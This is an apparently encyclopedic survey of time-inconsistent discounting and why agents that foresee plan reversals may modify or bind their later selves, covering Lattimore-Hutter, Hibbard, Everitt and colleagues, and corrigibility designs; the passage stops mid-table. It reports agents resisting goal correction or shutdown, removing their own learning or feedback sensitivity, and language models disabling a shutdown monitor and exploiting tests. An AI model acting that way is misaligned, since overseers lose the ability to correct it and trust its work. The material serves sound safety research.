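# Time-Inconsistent Discounting and the Incentive to Self-Modify

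## Discounting, reversed plans and agents that can change themselves

Time-inconsistent discounting weights future rewards in a way that can change an agent's ranking of two plans merely because time passes, so the agent may drop a plan although it has learned nothing new. To discount is to multiply each future reward by a weight, usually a smaller one the longer the wait. Some weights never cause such reversals. Economists use discounting to model saving and borrowing. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with agents that act to collect reward, use it partly because the rewards of an agent with no fixed lifespan could otherwise add up to infinity.

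An agent that foresees reversing its plans, and that can change its own program, has a motive to change the program before the reversal happens. Discount weights that never produce reversals don't create this motive. Theorists have worked out parts of this argument for idealized agents with unlimited computing power, and they disagree about how far it applies.

### The agent

The usual setting is an agent interacting with an environment in time steps. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses a very general form of it. At step $t$ the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history is the record of everything so far, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The environment is a probability distribution over the next observation and reward, given the history and the latest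 action. Because rewards may depend on the whole history, the model can represent a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same thing two nights in a row.

The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed as a universal agent, meant to do well in any computable environment. Because AIXI isn't told which environment it is in, it starts from a mixture of all the computable ones, with more weight on those that a short program can describe, and adjusts the weights as evidence comes in. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward under that mixture. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes it as the optimal policy in the mixture environment. No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for an arbitrary environment. It is of interest as a limiting case, and *From AGI to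 ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts universal AI at the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

Like any other agent, AIXI needs discount weights. The planning formula in *Quantum AIXI* (2025) multiplies a reward by $\gamma$ for every step of delay and ignores rewards after a fixed lifetime. These weights keep the agent's plans consistent over time, but other weights can lead it to reverse them.

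### Discount vectors and discount matrices

A discount vector is the list of weights that an agent at one moment gives to rewards at each future step. Write $d^k$ for the vector the agent uses at step $k$, and $d^k_t$ for the weight it then gives to the reward at step $t$. The value of a plan at step $k$ is

$$V_k = \sum_{t=k}^{\infty} d^k_t \, r_t ,$$

with expected rewards in place of certain ones if the environment involves chance. Multiplying a whole vector by a positive constant changes no choice, because it scales the value of every plan alike. The discount matrix is the collection of all the vectors $d^1, d^2, d^3, \dots$ that the agent uses over its life.

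Paul Samuelson's discounted-utility model of 1937, still the common one in economics and computer science, has a single list of weights that slides forward with the agent, so that only the delay $t-k$ matters. Lattimore and Hutter allow any matrix at all. One reason is that people seem to grow less short-sighted as they get older, which a sliding list cannot represent. The main cases are these:

| Discounting | Weight $d^k_t$ for $t \ge k$ |
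|---|---|
| Geometric | $\gamma^{\,t-k}$, with $0<\gamma<1$ |
| Hyperbolic | $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$, with $\kappa>0$ |
| Constant horizon | 1 if $t-k<H$, otherwise 0 |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if $t<m$, otherwise 0 |

Geometric weights shrink by the same factor at every step. One justification is that an agent would weight the future this way if it had a constant chance $1-\gamma$ of dying at each step and did not care what happened afterwards. The choice of $\gamma$ also determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks, which is about 10 to 20 steps at $\gamma=0.95$, according to *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006). Hyperbolic weights fall steeply at short delays but so slowly at long ones that their sum is infinite, so an agent that uses them over an endless life needs either a slightly steeper formula or an environment whose rewards fade.

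The last two rows look alike but describe agents that behave very differently. A constant-horizon agent, such as a chess program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead, always looks $H$ steps ahead, so its horizon moves forward with each step. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, the cut-off stays at step $m$.

### A reversal in two days

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), gives an example that can be checked by hand. An agent weights money by $1/(1+\text{delay})$, with the delay in days, which is the hyperbolic formula with $\kappa=1$. On Monday, the agent knows that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday.

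On Monday, the 16 is one day away and worth $16 \times \tfrac12 = 8$, while the 30 is two days away and worth $30 \times \tfrac13 = 10$. The agent therefore hopes that it will wait on Tuesday. On Tuesday, the 16 is available immediately and worth 16, while the 30 is one day away and worth $30 \times \tfrac12 = 15$, so the agent takes the 16. The payments have not changed, and on Monday the agent correctly predicted what Tuesday would offer.

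From Monday to Tuesday, the agent's weight on Wednesday relative to its weight on Tuesday falls from $\tfrac13 / \tfrac12 = \tfrac23$ to $\tfrac12 / 1 = \tfrac12$. Waiting is worthwhile if this ratio exceeds $16/30$, about 0.53, which lies between the two values. If the Wednesday payment had been 40, the threshold would have been 0.4, and the agent would have preferred to wait whether it decided on Monday or Tuesday. Under geometric discounting the ratio is $\gamma$ on both days, so no pair of payments can produce a reversal.

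People's preferences seem to change in a similar way as rewards get closer. Lattimore and Hutter cite experiments in which many subjects preferred \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but preferred \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting is a popular explanation for these preferences.

### When plans survive

Lattimore and Hutter call a discount matrix time-consistent if, in every environment and after every history, the vectors the agent has used up to that point all recommend the same policy. Their Theorem 13 gives the exact condition. A discount matrix is time-consistent if and only if for each $k$ there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

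$$d^k_t = \alpha_k \, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k .$$

Each later vector, in other words, must be a rescaling of the part of the first vector that still lies ahead.

Geometric weights satisfy the condition with $\alpha_k = \gamma^{-(k-1)}$. A fixed lifetime satisfies it trivially, since the agent uses the same list of weights throughout. The weights in the Monday example fail. Monday's vector gives Tuesday $\tfrac12$ and Wednesday $\tfrac13$, while Tuesday's vector gives them 1 and $\tfrac12$, so Tuesday's weight is multiplied by 2 and Wednesday's by 1.5. A constant horizon of two steps also fails, because the reward at step 3 has weight 0 at step 1 and weight 1 at step 2, and no factor turns 0 into 1.

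The words "in every environment" matter because an agent with inconsistent weights may never reverse a plan if the payments never fall in the range that causes a reversal, as with the 40 on Wednesday. Lattimore and Hutter think this is why game-playing programs with a fixed search depth seldom have serious problems.

The theorem also allows many kinds of discounting besides geometric. In fixed-date discounting, weights belong to calendar dates, and every later self uses the weights of one chosen moment. If every later self keeps using the first vector, the agent is consistent whatever that vector's shape. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, single out power discounting, $d^k_t = t^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1$, where $t$ counts from the start of the agent's life. How far ahead an agent with these weights looks grows roughly in proportion to its age, yet it never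 reverses a plan.

Half a century earlier, the economist Robert Strotz had distinguished between delays and dates in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He imagines looking forward to champagne on September 26. The weight he gives that day will probably grow as it approaches if he cares about it because of how far away it is, but will stay the same if he cares because it is his birthday. Strotz proved that when weights depend only on delay, only geometric discounting guarantees that a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will keep confirming it. He called this the harmony case. To keep confirming a plan that divides consumption between 1957 and 1958, a person must weigh the two years against each other in 1957 exactly as in 1956. With delay-based weights, this holds for every pair of years only if each extra year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion.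 Strotz worked in continuous time, with a consumer spreading a fixed stock over a lifetime. The condition in Theorem 13 gives the same result for an agent acting in steps.

### Naive and sophisticated planners

How a time-inconsistent agent behaves depends on what it expects of its successors, which are the same agent at later time steps, each treated as a separate decision-maker. A naive planner wrongly expects its successors to share its current discount weights, while a sophisticated planner correctly predicts how their weights will differ.

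A naive agent can miss out on all reward by repeatedly changing its plan. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent may at each step either collect a reward, after which it gets nothing more, or move on. The reward is $\tfrac12$ at the first step, $\tfrac23$ at the second, $\tfrac34$ at the third, and so on towards 1. A naive agent with a constant horizon of two steps moves on at step 1, intending to collect $\tfrac23$ at step 2. At step 2 the $\tfrac34$ has come within its horizon, so it moves on again, and because the same thing happens at every later step, it never collects anything. An agent that discounts geometrically with $\gamma=0.9$ would plan at the outset to stop at the third step, and would do so. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) gives the everyday example of a person who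 plans to do a task in two hours and an hour later plans to do it in another two.

Sophistication changes an agent's behaviour even if the agent cannot control its successors. Suppose that on Monday the agent in the earlier example can also take 9 immediately if it gives up Tuesday's choice. A naive planner refuses because it expects to wait for the 30, which it values at 10. On Tuesday it takes the 16 instead, which is worth 8 by Monday's weights. A sophisticated planner knows that its Tuesday successor would take the 16, so it accepts the 9.

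Strotz identified two strategies for a person who recognises the problem. The first is to precommit by removing the later options or attaching a penalty to them. The second, which he called consistent planning, is to choose the best plan among those the person will actually follow. Lattimore and Hutter model consistent planning as a game with one player per time step, each with its own discount vector. In an equilibrium policy (in game theory, a subgame-perfect equilibrium), no single time-step self gains by departing from the policy, given what the other selves do. To follow such a policy, the agent has to know all of its future discount vectors exactly, which is a strong requirement.

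### Agents that can change themselves

Strotz's examples of precommitment include insurance policies, Christmas savings clubs and joining the army. An artificial agent may be able to precommit more directly, by modifying itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models self-modification as part of an ordinary action. At each step the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy that will choose its next action. It leaves itself unchanged by choosing the policy it already has. In a second version of the model, instead of choosing its next policy directly, the agent chooses its next utility function, which scores how good a history is, and the new policy follows from that function.

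Under this definition, a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code modifies itself, and so does a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. Ordinary learning does not count, since an agent that learns is following one policy whose actions depend on the history. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers by letting it make any modification at any time.

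Binding is any act that restricts what an agent's successors can or will choose, and self-modification is one form of it. The recovering alcoholic in Lattimore and Hutter who pours the drink away in the morning binds the evening self without changing it. The value of binding is how much the agent gains, by its present weights, if its successors follow its present plan instead of their own. On Monday in the example, this gain is 10 − 8 = 2.

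Whether an agent notices such a gain depends on how it evaluates a modification. Everitt and colleagues define a realistic value function as one that predicts how the modified agent will behave and evaluates the outcome with the current utility function. The paper's main theorem is that agents that plan with such a function make only harmless changes to themselves. The theorem assumes a single geometric discount factor throughout.

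Writers disagree about whether an agent with time-inconsistent discounting would modify itself. Many follow a 2008 argument by Stephen Omohundro and hold that a capable agent will protect its goals, since a successor with different goals would serve its current ones badly. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) extends this conclusion to discounting, arguing that its agent will not choose to modify "its utility function or temporal discount". Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an agent with inconsistent weights may do so, because its later selves are in effect other agents and it can gain by changing how they choose. A third view is that the agent can leave itself unmodified and plan around its later selves' choices, as in the equilibrium policy. A fourth is that nothing needs fixing, because a person whose preferences differ from one date to the next is no more irrational than two people who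 disagree. Those who expect self-modification must still explain what the agent would become and whether it would foresee its reversals, since a naive planner does not expect to change its plans and so sees no reason to bind its later selves.

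## The view that consistent agents preserve their goals

Stephen Omohundro set out the argument for goal preservation in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. An agent compares its options, including changing its goal, by how well they serve its current goal. It can expect that if it changed that goal, its later self would work for something else. In Everitt and colleagues' summary, the agent wants its future self to pursue the same goal because that makes the goal more likely to be achieved. Omohundro concluded that sufficiently intelligent systems will tend to avoid changing their goals and to protect them from corruption by other agents.

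An agent can have reason to preserve its goal without being attached to it. A chess program whose goal is to win will resist being changed into one whose goal is to lose, because it would then win fewer games. The same reasoning applies to being switched off. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" and treats shutdown as one kind of goal change.

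Omohundro's argument rests on an easily overlooked premise, that an agent that does not modify itself will keep pursuing its present goal. Geometric discounting ensures this as far as discount weights are concerned, because every later self ranks plans as the present one does. Omohundro wrote without mathematics, so he did not have to specify a kind of discounting, but those who later turned his argument into theorems had to.

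### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own source code at any step, including its utility function. Before it makes a change, it must prove that the change will raise its expected utility. According to Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions*, which extends goal preservation to discounting, Schmidhuber's rule requires a strict increase, so the machine does not make changes that would leave its expected utility the same.

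In the passage that Hibbard quotes, Schmidhuber says that the machine can rewrite its utility function only if it first proves the rewrite "useful according to the present utility function". He did not conclude that the machine never changes its utility function. To conclude that it preserves its goals, one must also show that no change of goal ever looks useful by the present goal.

### Hibbard's Proposition 4

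Hibbard proved this for one class of agents. In his model, a policy $\pi$ takes the history $h$ and returns both an action $a'$ and the policy $\pi'$ that will choose next. The value of a policy is

$$v(\pi,h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi',ha'), \qquad v(\pi,ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(\pi,hao),$$

where $u$ is the utility function, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $\rho(o \mid ha)$ the probability that the agent gives to observation $o$ after history $h$ and action $a$. The agent's own policy, $\pi^*$, always picks the pair of action and next policy with the highest value. If keeping $\pi^*$ ties with switching to something else, it keeps $\pi^*$.

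Proposition 4 states that $\pi^*$ then chooses itself as the next policy after every history. The proposition assumes that $\gamma$ is constant and that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, the agent would do strictly better by taking an action $a'$ and switching to another policy than by keeping $\pi^*$ with any action. Then switching must also be better than taking $a'$ and keeping $\pi^*$. Since the action is the same, the other policy must have a higher value after at least one of the observations that can follow. The utility up to that point is the same under both policies, so the advantage must come from the actions that follow. But $\pi^*$ gives the best available action after every history, so no other policy can have this advantage.

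In the last step, Hibbard cancels $\gamma$ from both sides of an inequality. He can do this because the agent ranks future histories at one step exactly as it will rank them at the next. If the later self weighed the same rewards differently, $\pi^*$'s choice could be the best by the later weights but poor by the earlier ones.

### Which discounting the proof covers

Hibbard claims that the agent will not change its temporal discount, which raises the question of whether his weights depend on delays or dates. In the general framework at the start of his paper, an agent at time $t$ gives a history of length $|h|$ the weight $w(|h|-t)$, which depends on delay. The function $w$ can have any shape as long as its values lie between 0 and 1 and have a finite sum. Most such weights are time-inconsistent.

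In the section with Proposition 4, Hibbard replaces $w$ with a constant factor $\gamma$ for each step, explaining that simple recursive formulas for the value of a policy require it. The proof therefore covers only geometric discounting, where it makes no difference whether the weights are attached to delays or to dates.

This leaves out three of his own four examples, which are kinds of agent that Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had studied. The goal-seeking agent uses $w(t)=2^{-t}$, which is geometric. The reinforcement-learning and prediction-seeking agents give equal weight to everything up to a constant horizon $m$, and the knowledge-seeking agent gives weight only to the moment exactly $m$ steps ahead. The horizons of these last three agents move forward with them, so the agents fail Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time-consistency, and Proposition 4 gives no reason to think that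 any of them would keep its discount function.

### Three ways to value a modification

Everitt and colleagues proved a stronger result and showed that goal preservation fails for agents that evaluate the future in the wrong way. In their policy-modification model, an action is a pair $a_t = (\check a_t, \pi_{t+1})$ of a world action and the next policy. In their utility-modification model, an action is a pair $(\check a_t, u_{t+1})$ of a world action and the next utility function, and the agent then follows a policy that is optimal for $u_{t+1}$.

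The agent can only switch to policies that have a name, such as a computer program that carries them out. Some policies have no name, because each policy specifies which named policy to adopt after every history, and there are always more such rules than names. In the ordinary setting without self-modification, choosing a utility function is no more restrictive than choosing a policy, because any policy is optimal for some utility function. For example, it is optimal for a function that gives full utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes.

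What the agent does with these powers depends on how it computes the value of an action. Let $h$ be the history before step $k$, and $h'$ the same history extended by the action $a_k$ and the percept that follows it (everything the environment sends back in that step). An agent that makes its evaluation at step $t$ can use any of three formulas:

| Value function | Value of taking $a_k$ after $h$ |
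|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $\mathbb{E}\left[u_{k+1}(h') + \gamma V^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(h')\right]$ |
| Ignorant | $\mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(h')\right]$ |
| Realistic | $\mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\mathrm{re},\pi_{k+1}}(h')\right]$ |

Here $V$ is the value of following a policy from $h'$ onwards. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent scores every step with its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy $\pi$ will keep choosing its actions even after a modification. The realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts that the modified policy $\pi_{k+1}$ will choose its actions.

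Everitt and colleagues compare the three using an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility at each step is the reward it receives, which depends on making legal moves and winning. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command to replace its utility function with the constant 1, which gives every situation the maximum score.

Some made-up numbers show how far apart the formulas are. Suppose that the agent plays one game per step, with a utility of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. It wins 60 per cent of its games when it tries and 10 per cent when it moves at random, as it might once every outcome scored the same. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a modification that takes effect from the next game, the values are:

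| Value function | Keep the utility function | Replace it with the constant 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The 6 is $0.6/(1-0.9)$, the discounted total from winning 60 per cent of games for ever. The 1.5 is 0.6 for the current game plus $0.9 \times 1$ for all the badly played games after it.

### Theorems 14 and 15

Theorem 14 covers the hedonistic agent. No utility function can give more than 1 per step, so no plan can be worth more than $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. A policy that always switches to the constant function reaches this maximum after every history, so it is optimal. Everitt and colleagues note that the result still holds if the agent knows which policy will be acting later, because the problem comes from evaluating outcomes with the future utility function.

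After the switch, the chess agent no longer cares about chess. It might care only about surviving to keep getting perfect scores, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether anyone turns it off. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this from wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the evidence or reward it receives from outside but leaves its utility function unchanged.

Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant value function gives the same value to two policies that behave identically except for making different modifications at one step. This is because it is calculated as if the current policy will keep acting in either case, and neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility function depends on which modification it made. The agent is therefore indifferent between the modifications, and may reprogram itself or damage its own circuits by accident. This is the usual situation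 of an agent whose model of the world leaves out the agent itself. An agent that understands self-modification could in principle use the same value function, and would then be just as careless about modifying itself.

### Theorem 16, step by step

Theorem 16 concerns the realistic agent. Suppose that its beliefs and its initial utility function $u_1$ don't depend on modifications, and that its initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal for the realistic value function. Then at every step $t$, after any history $h$ that the agent's own choices can lead to,

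$$Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}(h\,\pi_1(h)),$$

where $Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}$ is the realistic value of an action by the initial utility function. Whatever policy the agent has adopted by step $t$, the action it takes is as good by the original standard as the one its original policy would have taken.

Before starting the induction, Everitt and colleagues show that some optimal policy never modifies itself. The value of acting optimally from any point on therefore doesn't depend on past modifications, so they can compare policies without tracking those modifications.

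The induction begins at step 1, where $\pi_1$ acts optimally by assumption. Suppose the policy in charge at step $t$ acts optimally by doing $\check a_t$ in the world and installing $\pi_{t+1}$, but $\pi_{t+1}$ would act suboptimally after some percept $e'$. If the agent had reinstalled $\pi_1$ instead, it would have done at least as well after every percept and strictly better after $e'$. The agent assigns every percept a positive probability, so installing $\pi_1$ has strictly higher expected value than installing $\pi_{t+1}$. This contradicts the assumption that the action at step $t$ was optimal. So $\pi_{t+1}$ must act optimally after every percept, and the same reasoning applies to every later step.

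The chess agent therefore leaves the command alone even if it discovers it, because using it would make its later self play worse and score lower by $u_1$. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent might still cheat by tampering with the chessboard program so that it gives rewards for games the agent hasn't won.

### "All optimal policies" and "some optimal policy"

Hibbard assumes that the agent keeps its policy unless a change would be a strict improvement, so his result shows only that at least one optimal policy involves no self-modification. Everitt and colleagues object that the same is true of ignorant agents. An ignorant agent sees no difference between keeping its policy and wrecking it, so if it never modifies itself, that is entirely because it breaks every tie in favour of keeping its policy.

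Under Theorem 16, every optimal policy is safe, however the agent breaks ties. This is more useful to a designer than Hibbard's result, because it rules out bad outcomes, whereas Hibbard's shows only that a good outcome is possible. The trade-off is that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay the same. The agent may rewrite its code to run faster, or even adopt a different utility function, provided that its behaviour is just as good as judged by the original utility function.

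Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, gave a shorter proof and claimed that the equality holds only "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. This correction seems to matter little here, because both papers assume a finite set of percepts, each with positive probability. Every finite percept sequence therefore has positive probability, so whatever holds with probability 1 at a given step holds for every sequence possible at that step.

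### What the theorem assumes

The induction relies on the single geometric discount factor at the step where it treats $\pi_1$ as a safe fallback. With this discounting, an agent that reinstalls its original policy gets a successor that maximises the original value function, which is the premise of Omohundro's argument. The premise would also hold if the discount weights were tied to fixed dates. But if the weights shift as the agent moves through time, an agent that does not modify itself can have a successor it disagrees with.

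The theorem also requires utilities and beliefs that are independent of modifications. For utilities, this means that changing itself doesn't in itself add to or reduce the agent's utility. A designer could penalise self-modification in the utility function, but it would be hard to write a penalty that spared useful changes such as faster code, and Theorem 16 makes the penalty unnecessary. For beliefs, it means that what the agent observes next doesn't depend on how it has changed itself. This may fail when others can inspect the agent. If an opponent could read the chess program's code and always resigned to programs with a particular goal, the program might win more games by adopting that goal.

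The agent also has to know what its modifications will do. Everitt and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption in later work, since a real agent would have to learn which of its actions alter it and how. The guarantee also covers only histories that the agent reaches, so a later policy can contain terrible instructions for situations that the agent's own choices rule out. This is harmless in the model, but it could matter if someone else's interference, which the model leaves out, put the agent in such a situation.

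The model exaggerates the agent's powers, which makes the result stronger. If an agent that could make any modification with a name declines the harmful ones, a less capable agent with the same value function will not make them either.

### Resistance to correction

An agent that protects its goal will do so even if the goal is mistaken. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if the designers specified $u_1$ wrongly and wanted to change it, a realistic agent would resist. Such an agent lacks corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

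Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that an agent can also become impossible to correct even if it never resists anyone. If human feedback tends to lower the utility a self-modifying agent expects, the agent has reason to make itself less sensitive to that feedback. It might reduce the weight its learning rule gives to corrections while still behaving well in every test. As a safeguard, they propose accepting a self-modification only if it preserves both the agent's utility and its ability to learn from correction. They add that this check must be outside the agent's control. This fits Theorem 16, since a realistic agent would remove any check that lowered its expected utility.

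The experiment by Wang and colleagues gives this only slight support. It compares a simple classifier whose training stops at a fixed limit with one that trains for longer. Accuracy is almost the same, at 0.917 and 0.915. The gap between test loss and training loss rises from 0.030 to 0.058, but the reported margins, 0.034 and 0.037, are larger than that difference. After a standard amount of corrective training, the classifier that trained for longer improves by 0.0044 and the other by 0.0050, with margins much larger than the difference. Neither classifier chooses to modify itself, and Wang and colleagues call the experiment a toy demonstration.

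### Goals that accept updates

Hudson tries to design goals that don't give the agent a reason to resist in the first place. He defines a goal as a reward function together with a discount factor, and changes both. The method has three parts. The agent gains the ability to refuse any update to its goal at no cost, so that it has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates in other ways. Its discount factor becomes 0, so it cares only about the reward for its current action. That reward is

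$$R_C(s,a_i) = Q_G(s,a_0) + \delta\,[i=1],$$

where $s$ is the current state, $i$ is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them, and the bracket equals 1 when $i=1$ and 0 otherwise. The term $Q_G(s,a_0)$ is the long-run value that the action would have under the original goal $G$ if the agent refused all updates, and $\delta$ is a small bonus for accepting them.

Hudson illustrates this with a grid in which an agent must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request to reach a target. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the requests. Under the original goal, the best option is to walk straight to the target and refuse any request. The second best is to press the button before going to the target, because the detour takes time, and the worst is to walk straight there and accept requests. After the transformation, the straight route has the same high value whether the agent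 accepts or refuses requests, except that accepting them earns a bonus, so the best option is to take the straight route and accept them.

The agent still plans for the long term in the sense that its reward is a prediction of long-run value, but that reward doesn't depend on what its successors go on to do. In Hudson's Theorem 3.1, the new goal is corrigible and doesn't reduce performance up to the first update request. The theorem requires an original goal that doesn't include its own preservation as an end, and an environment in which, broadly, the same action has the same effects whatever goal the agent has. Hudson also warns that the new goal doesn't discourage the agent from blocking updates when it gives up nothing by doing so, so designers must make sure that blocking always requires at least a small sacrifice.

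The range of discount factors that Everitt and colleagues consider excludes 0. An agent with a discount factor of 0 gives weight 1 to the current step and 0 to all later ones, which is a constant horizon of one step. Like any constant horizon, this is time-inconsistent. But the agent gains nothing by binding its successors, because it gives no weight to anything they could gain or lose. Inconsistent weights therefore create a motive for self-modification only if the agent also gives some weight to the period in which its successors will act.

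Hudson tested the idea in two small grid environments and with three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. In a version of the shutdown grid, agents with the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while agents under the other training methods almost never did. The language models were given coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected this plan in their reasoning. When they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of cases. Telling them that their goal was the transformed version reduced this to 1 per cent, though they still exploited the tests about 92 per cent of the time. Because Hudson changed only the prompt, the result shows that the models can follow a description of a corrigible goal, but not whether training on such a goal would make them adopt it.

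### Agents that rewrite themselves to stop learning

Everitt and colleagues mention two cases in which realistic agents do modify themselves. One is value learning, where the designers let the agent learn its utility function from experience instead of fixing it in advance. If learning replaces $u_1$ with a new function as evidence comes in, the agent can foresee that its later selves will pursue something other than $u_1$, and so has a reason to make itself stop learning.

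The other case is exploration. An agent that always takes the action that looks best may never discover that its beliefs about the world are wrong, so designers often make it experiment, for example by acting at random now and then. Such experiments usually lower expected utility by the agent's current beliefs, so a realistic agent may remove them from its program.

In both cases the agent modifies itself to preserve its goal. If it did nothing, its successors would not act as it now wants them to, so the premise behind Omohundro's argument fails. His reasoning about what the agent wants from its successors still applies, but it now gives the agent a reason to modify itself.

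### Agents that make mistakes

Theorem 16 also assumes that the agent optimises perfectly. Tětek and colleagues asked what happens if it falls slightly short, and kept the rest of the model. Their agent is an ε-optimizer, which means that the expected discounted utility it obtains is at most $\epsilon$ below the best possible. If the agent meets this standard at the start, then by their Theorem 7 the expected loss from step $t$ onwards, compared with going back to its initial policy, is at most

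$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1, so the bound grows exponentially until it reaches $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most that any agent can lose. The agent can therefore make large mistakes in the far future and still be within $\epsilon$ of the best plan at step 1.

Tětek and colleagues give an example in which such losses can occur. At each step the agent can take an action worth 1 or an action worth 0, and then hands over to a new version of itself. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the first 66 versions can take the good action and all later ones the bad action. Discounted to the first step, the loss is $10 \times 0.9^{66}$, slightly less than 0.01, but from step 67 onwards the agent gets nothing. Heavier discounting speeds up the decline. With $\gamma=0.5$ and the same $\epsilon$,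 the bound reaches its maximum after about eight steps.

This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every slightly imperfect agent will decline in this way. The same loss can also occur without self-modification, because policies in this model can depend on the whole history. A fixed policy that takes the good action for 66 steps and the bad action ever after would lose exactly as much. An agent that can't modify itself is safer only if its error stays below $\epsilon$ after every history, not just at the start. The result does show that a small error at the start guarantees little about later selves. People who discount only because planning far ahead is too difficult, but who care about the distant future, will mind losses that the agent has discounted almost to nothing.

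Tětek and colleagues consider agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or a wrong discount factor. The possible loss from these errors stays the same over time, and the ability to self-modify doesn't increase it. Such an agent acts consistently on its mistaken view and won't make a modification that looks bad from that view.

Their Theorem 13 deals with an agent that is too impatient, with a factor $\gamma$ below the correct factor $\gamma^*$. The loss doesn't grow, but it can be very large from the start. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, $\gamma^*=0.99$, and the agent can either get a utility of 1 at each of the first seven steps and nothing afterwards, or get nothing for seven steps and a utility of 1 at every step after that. At 0.9, the first option is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so the agent takes the first. At 0.99, they are worth 6.8 and 93.2,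 so the agent has given up about 86 out of a possible 100. This is close to the theorem's maximum loss of about 87 for these factors.

The impatient agent would not raise its discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 even if it could, because its successor would then make choices that are worse when judged at 0.9. It also has no need to bind its successors, since they will all use 0.9 too. Both factors in the theorem are geometric, so the agent and its later selves agree on how to value the future, although its designers value it differently.

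## The view that inconsistent agents will rewrite or bind their successors

Unlike an agent with a constant discount factor, an agent that foresees a shift in its discount weights has a motive to change what its later selves want or limit what they can do. Strotz made this argument about people, and Miller and Yampolskiy extended it to artificial agents. People can do little to change their own preferences, but artificial agents may be able to.

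### Strotz on precommitment

Economists noticed that people pay to restrain themselves long before they had a theory to explain it. According to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Alfred Marshall observed that the poor preferred to buy coal or alcohol in small amounts at retail prices, although a larger stock to keep at home would have been cheaper. Strotz was the first theorist to trace the need for such commitments to non-geometric discounting.

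In Strotz's account, a man drops yesterday's plan because today he is "a different person with a new discount function". Dropping it is rational, and so is trying to make tomorrow's self carry out today's plan. Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers who live off an estate. Each year the eldest divides the proceeds and then dies, and the next brother takes over with his own preferences. The current eldest can put the estate into an irrevocable trust, or give extra to his favourites now because they will be out of favour later.

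Strotz made a commitment of this kind himself by having his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, which meant giving up interest he could have used. He expected people to regret their commitments at times, "for otherwise precommitment would have had no purpose". His paper opens with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus tells his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

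An agent that binds its later selves serves its current preferences, which may be impatient. A person can commit to monthly saving, but can also take on debt that later selves must repay. Strotz mentions that the United States Army offered volunteers a furlough starting on the day they enlisted, which attracted men who wanted the security of the army but did not want to start serving yet.

### The value of binding

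The gain from binding can be written as a difference between two values. Let $V_k(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ by the weights $d^k$, and let $\pi_{\mathbf d}$ be what the agent does if every successor follows the plan that looks best by its own weights. The value of binding at step $k$ is

$$B_k = \max_{\pi} V_k(\pi) - V_k(\pi_{\mathbf d}).$$

It is never negative, because $\pi_{\mathbf d}$ is one of the policies over which the maximum runs. For the agent that will choose on Tuesday between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday, the values on Monday are:

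| Discounting | Monday's value of the 16 | Monday's value of the 30 | Tuesday's choice | Value of binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
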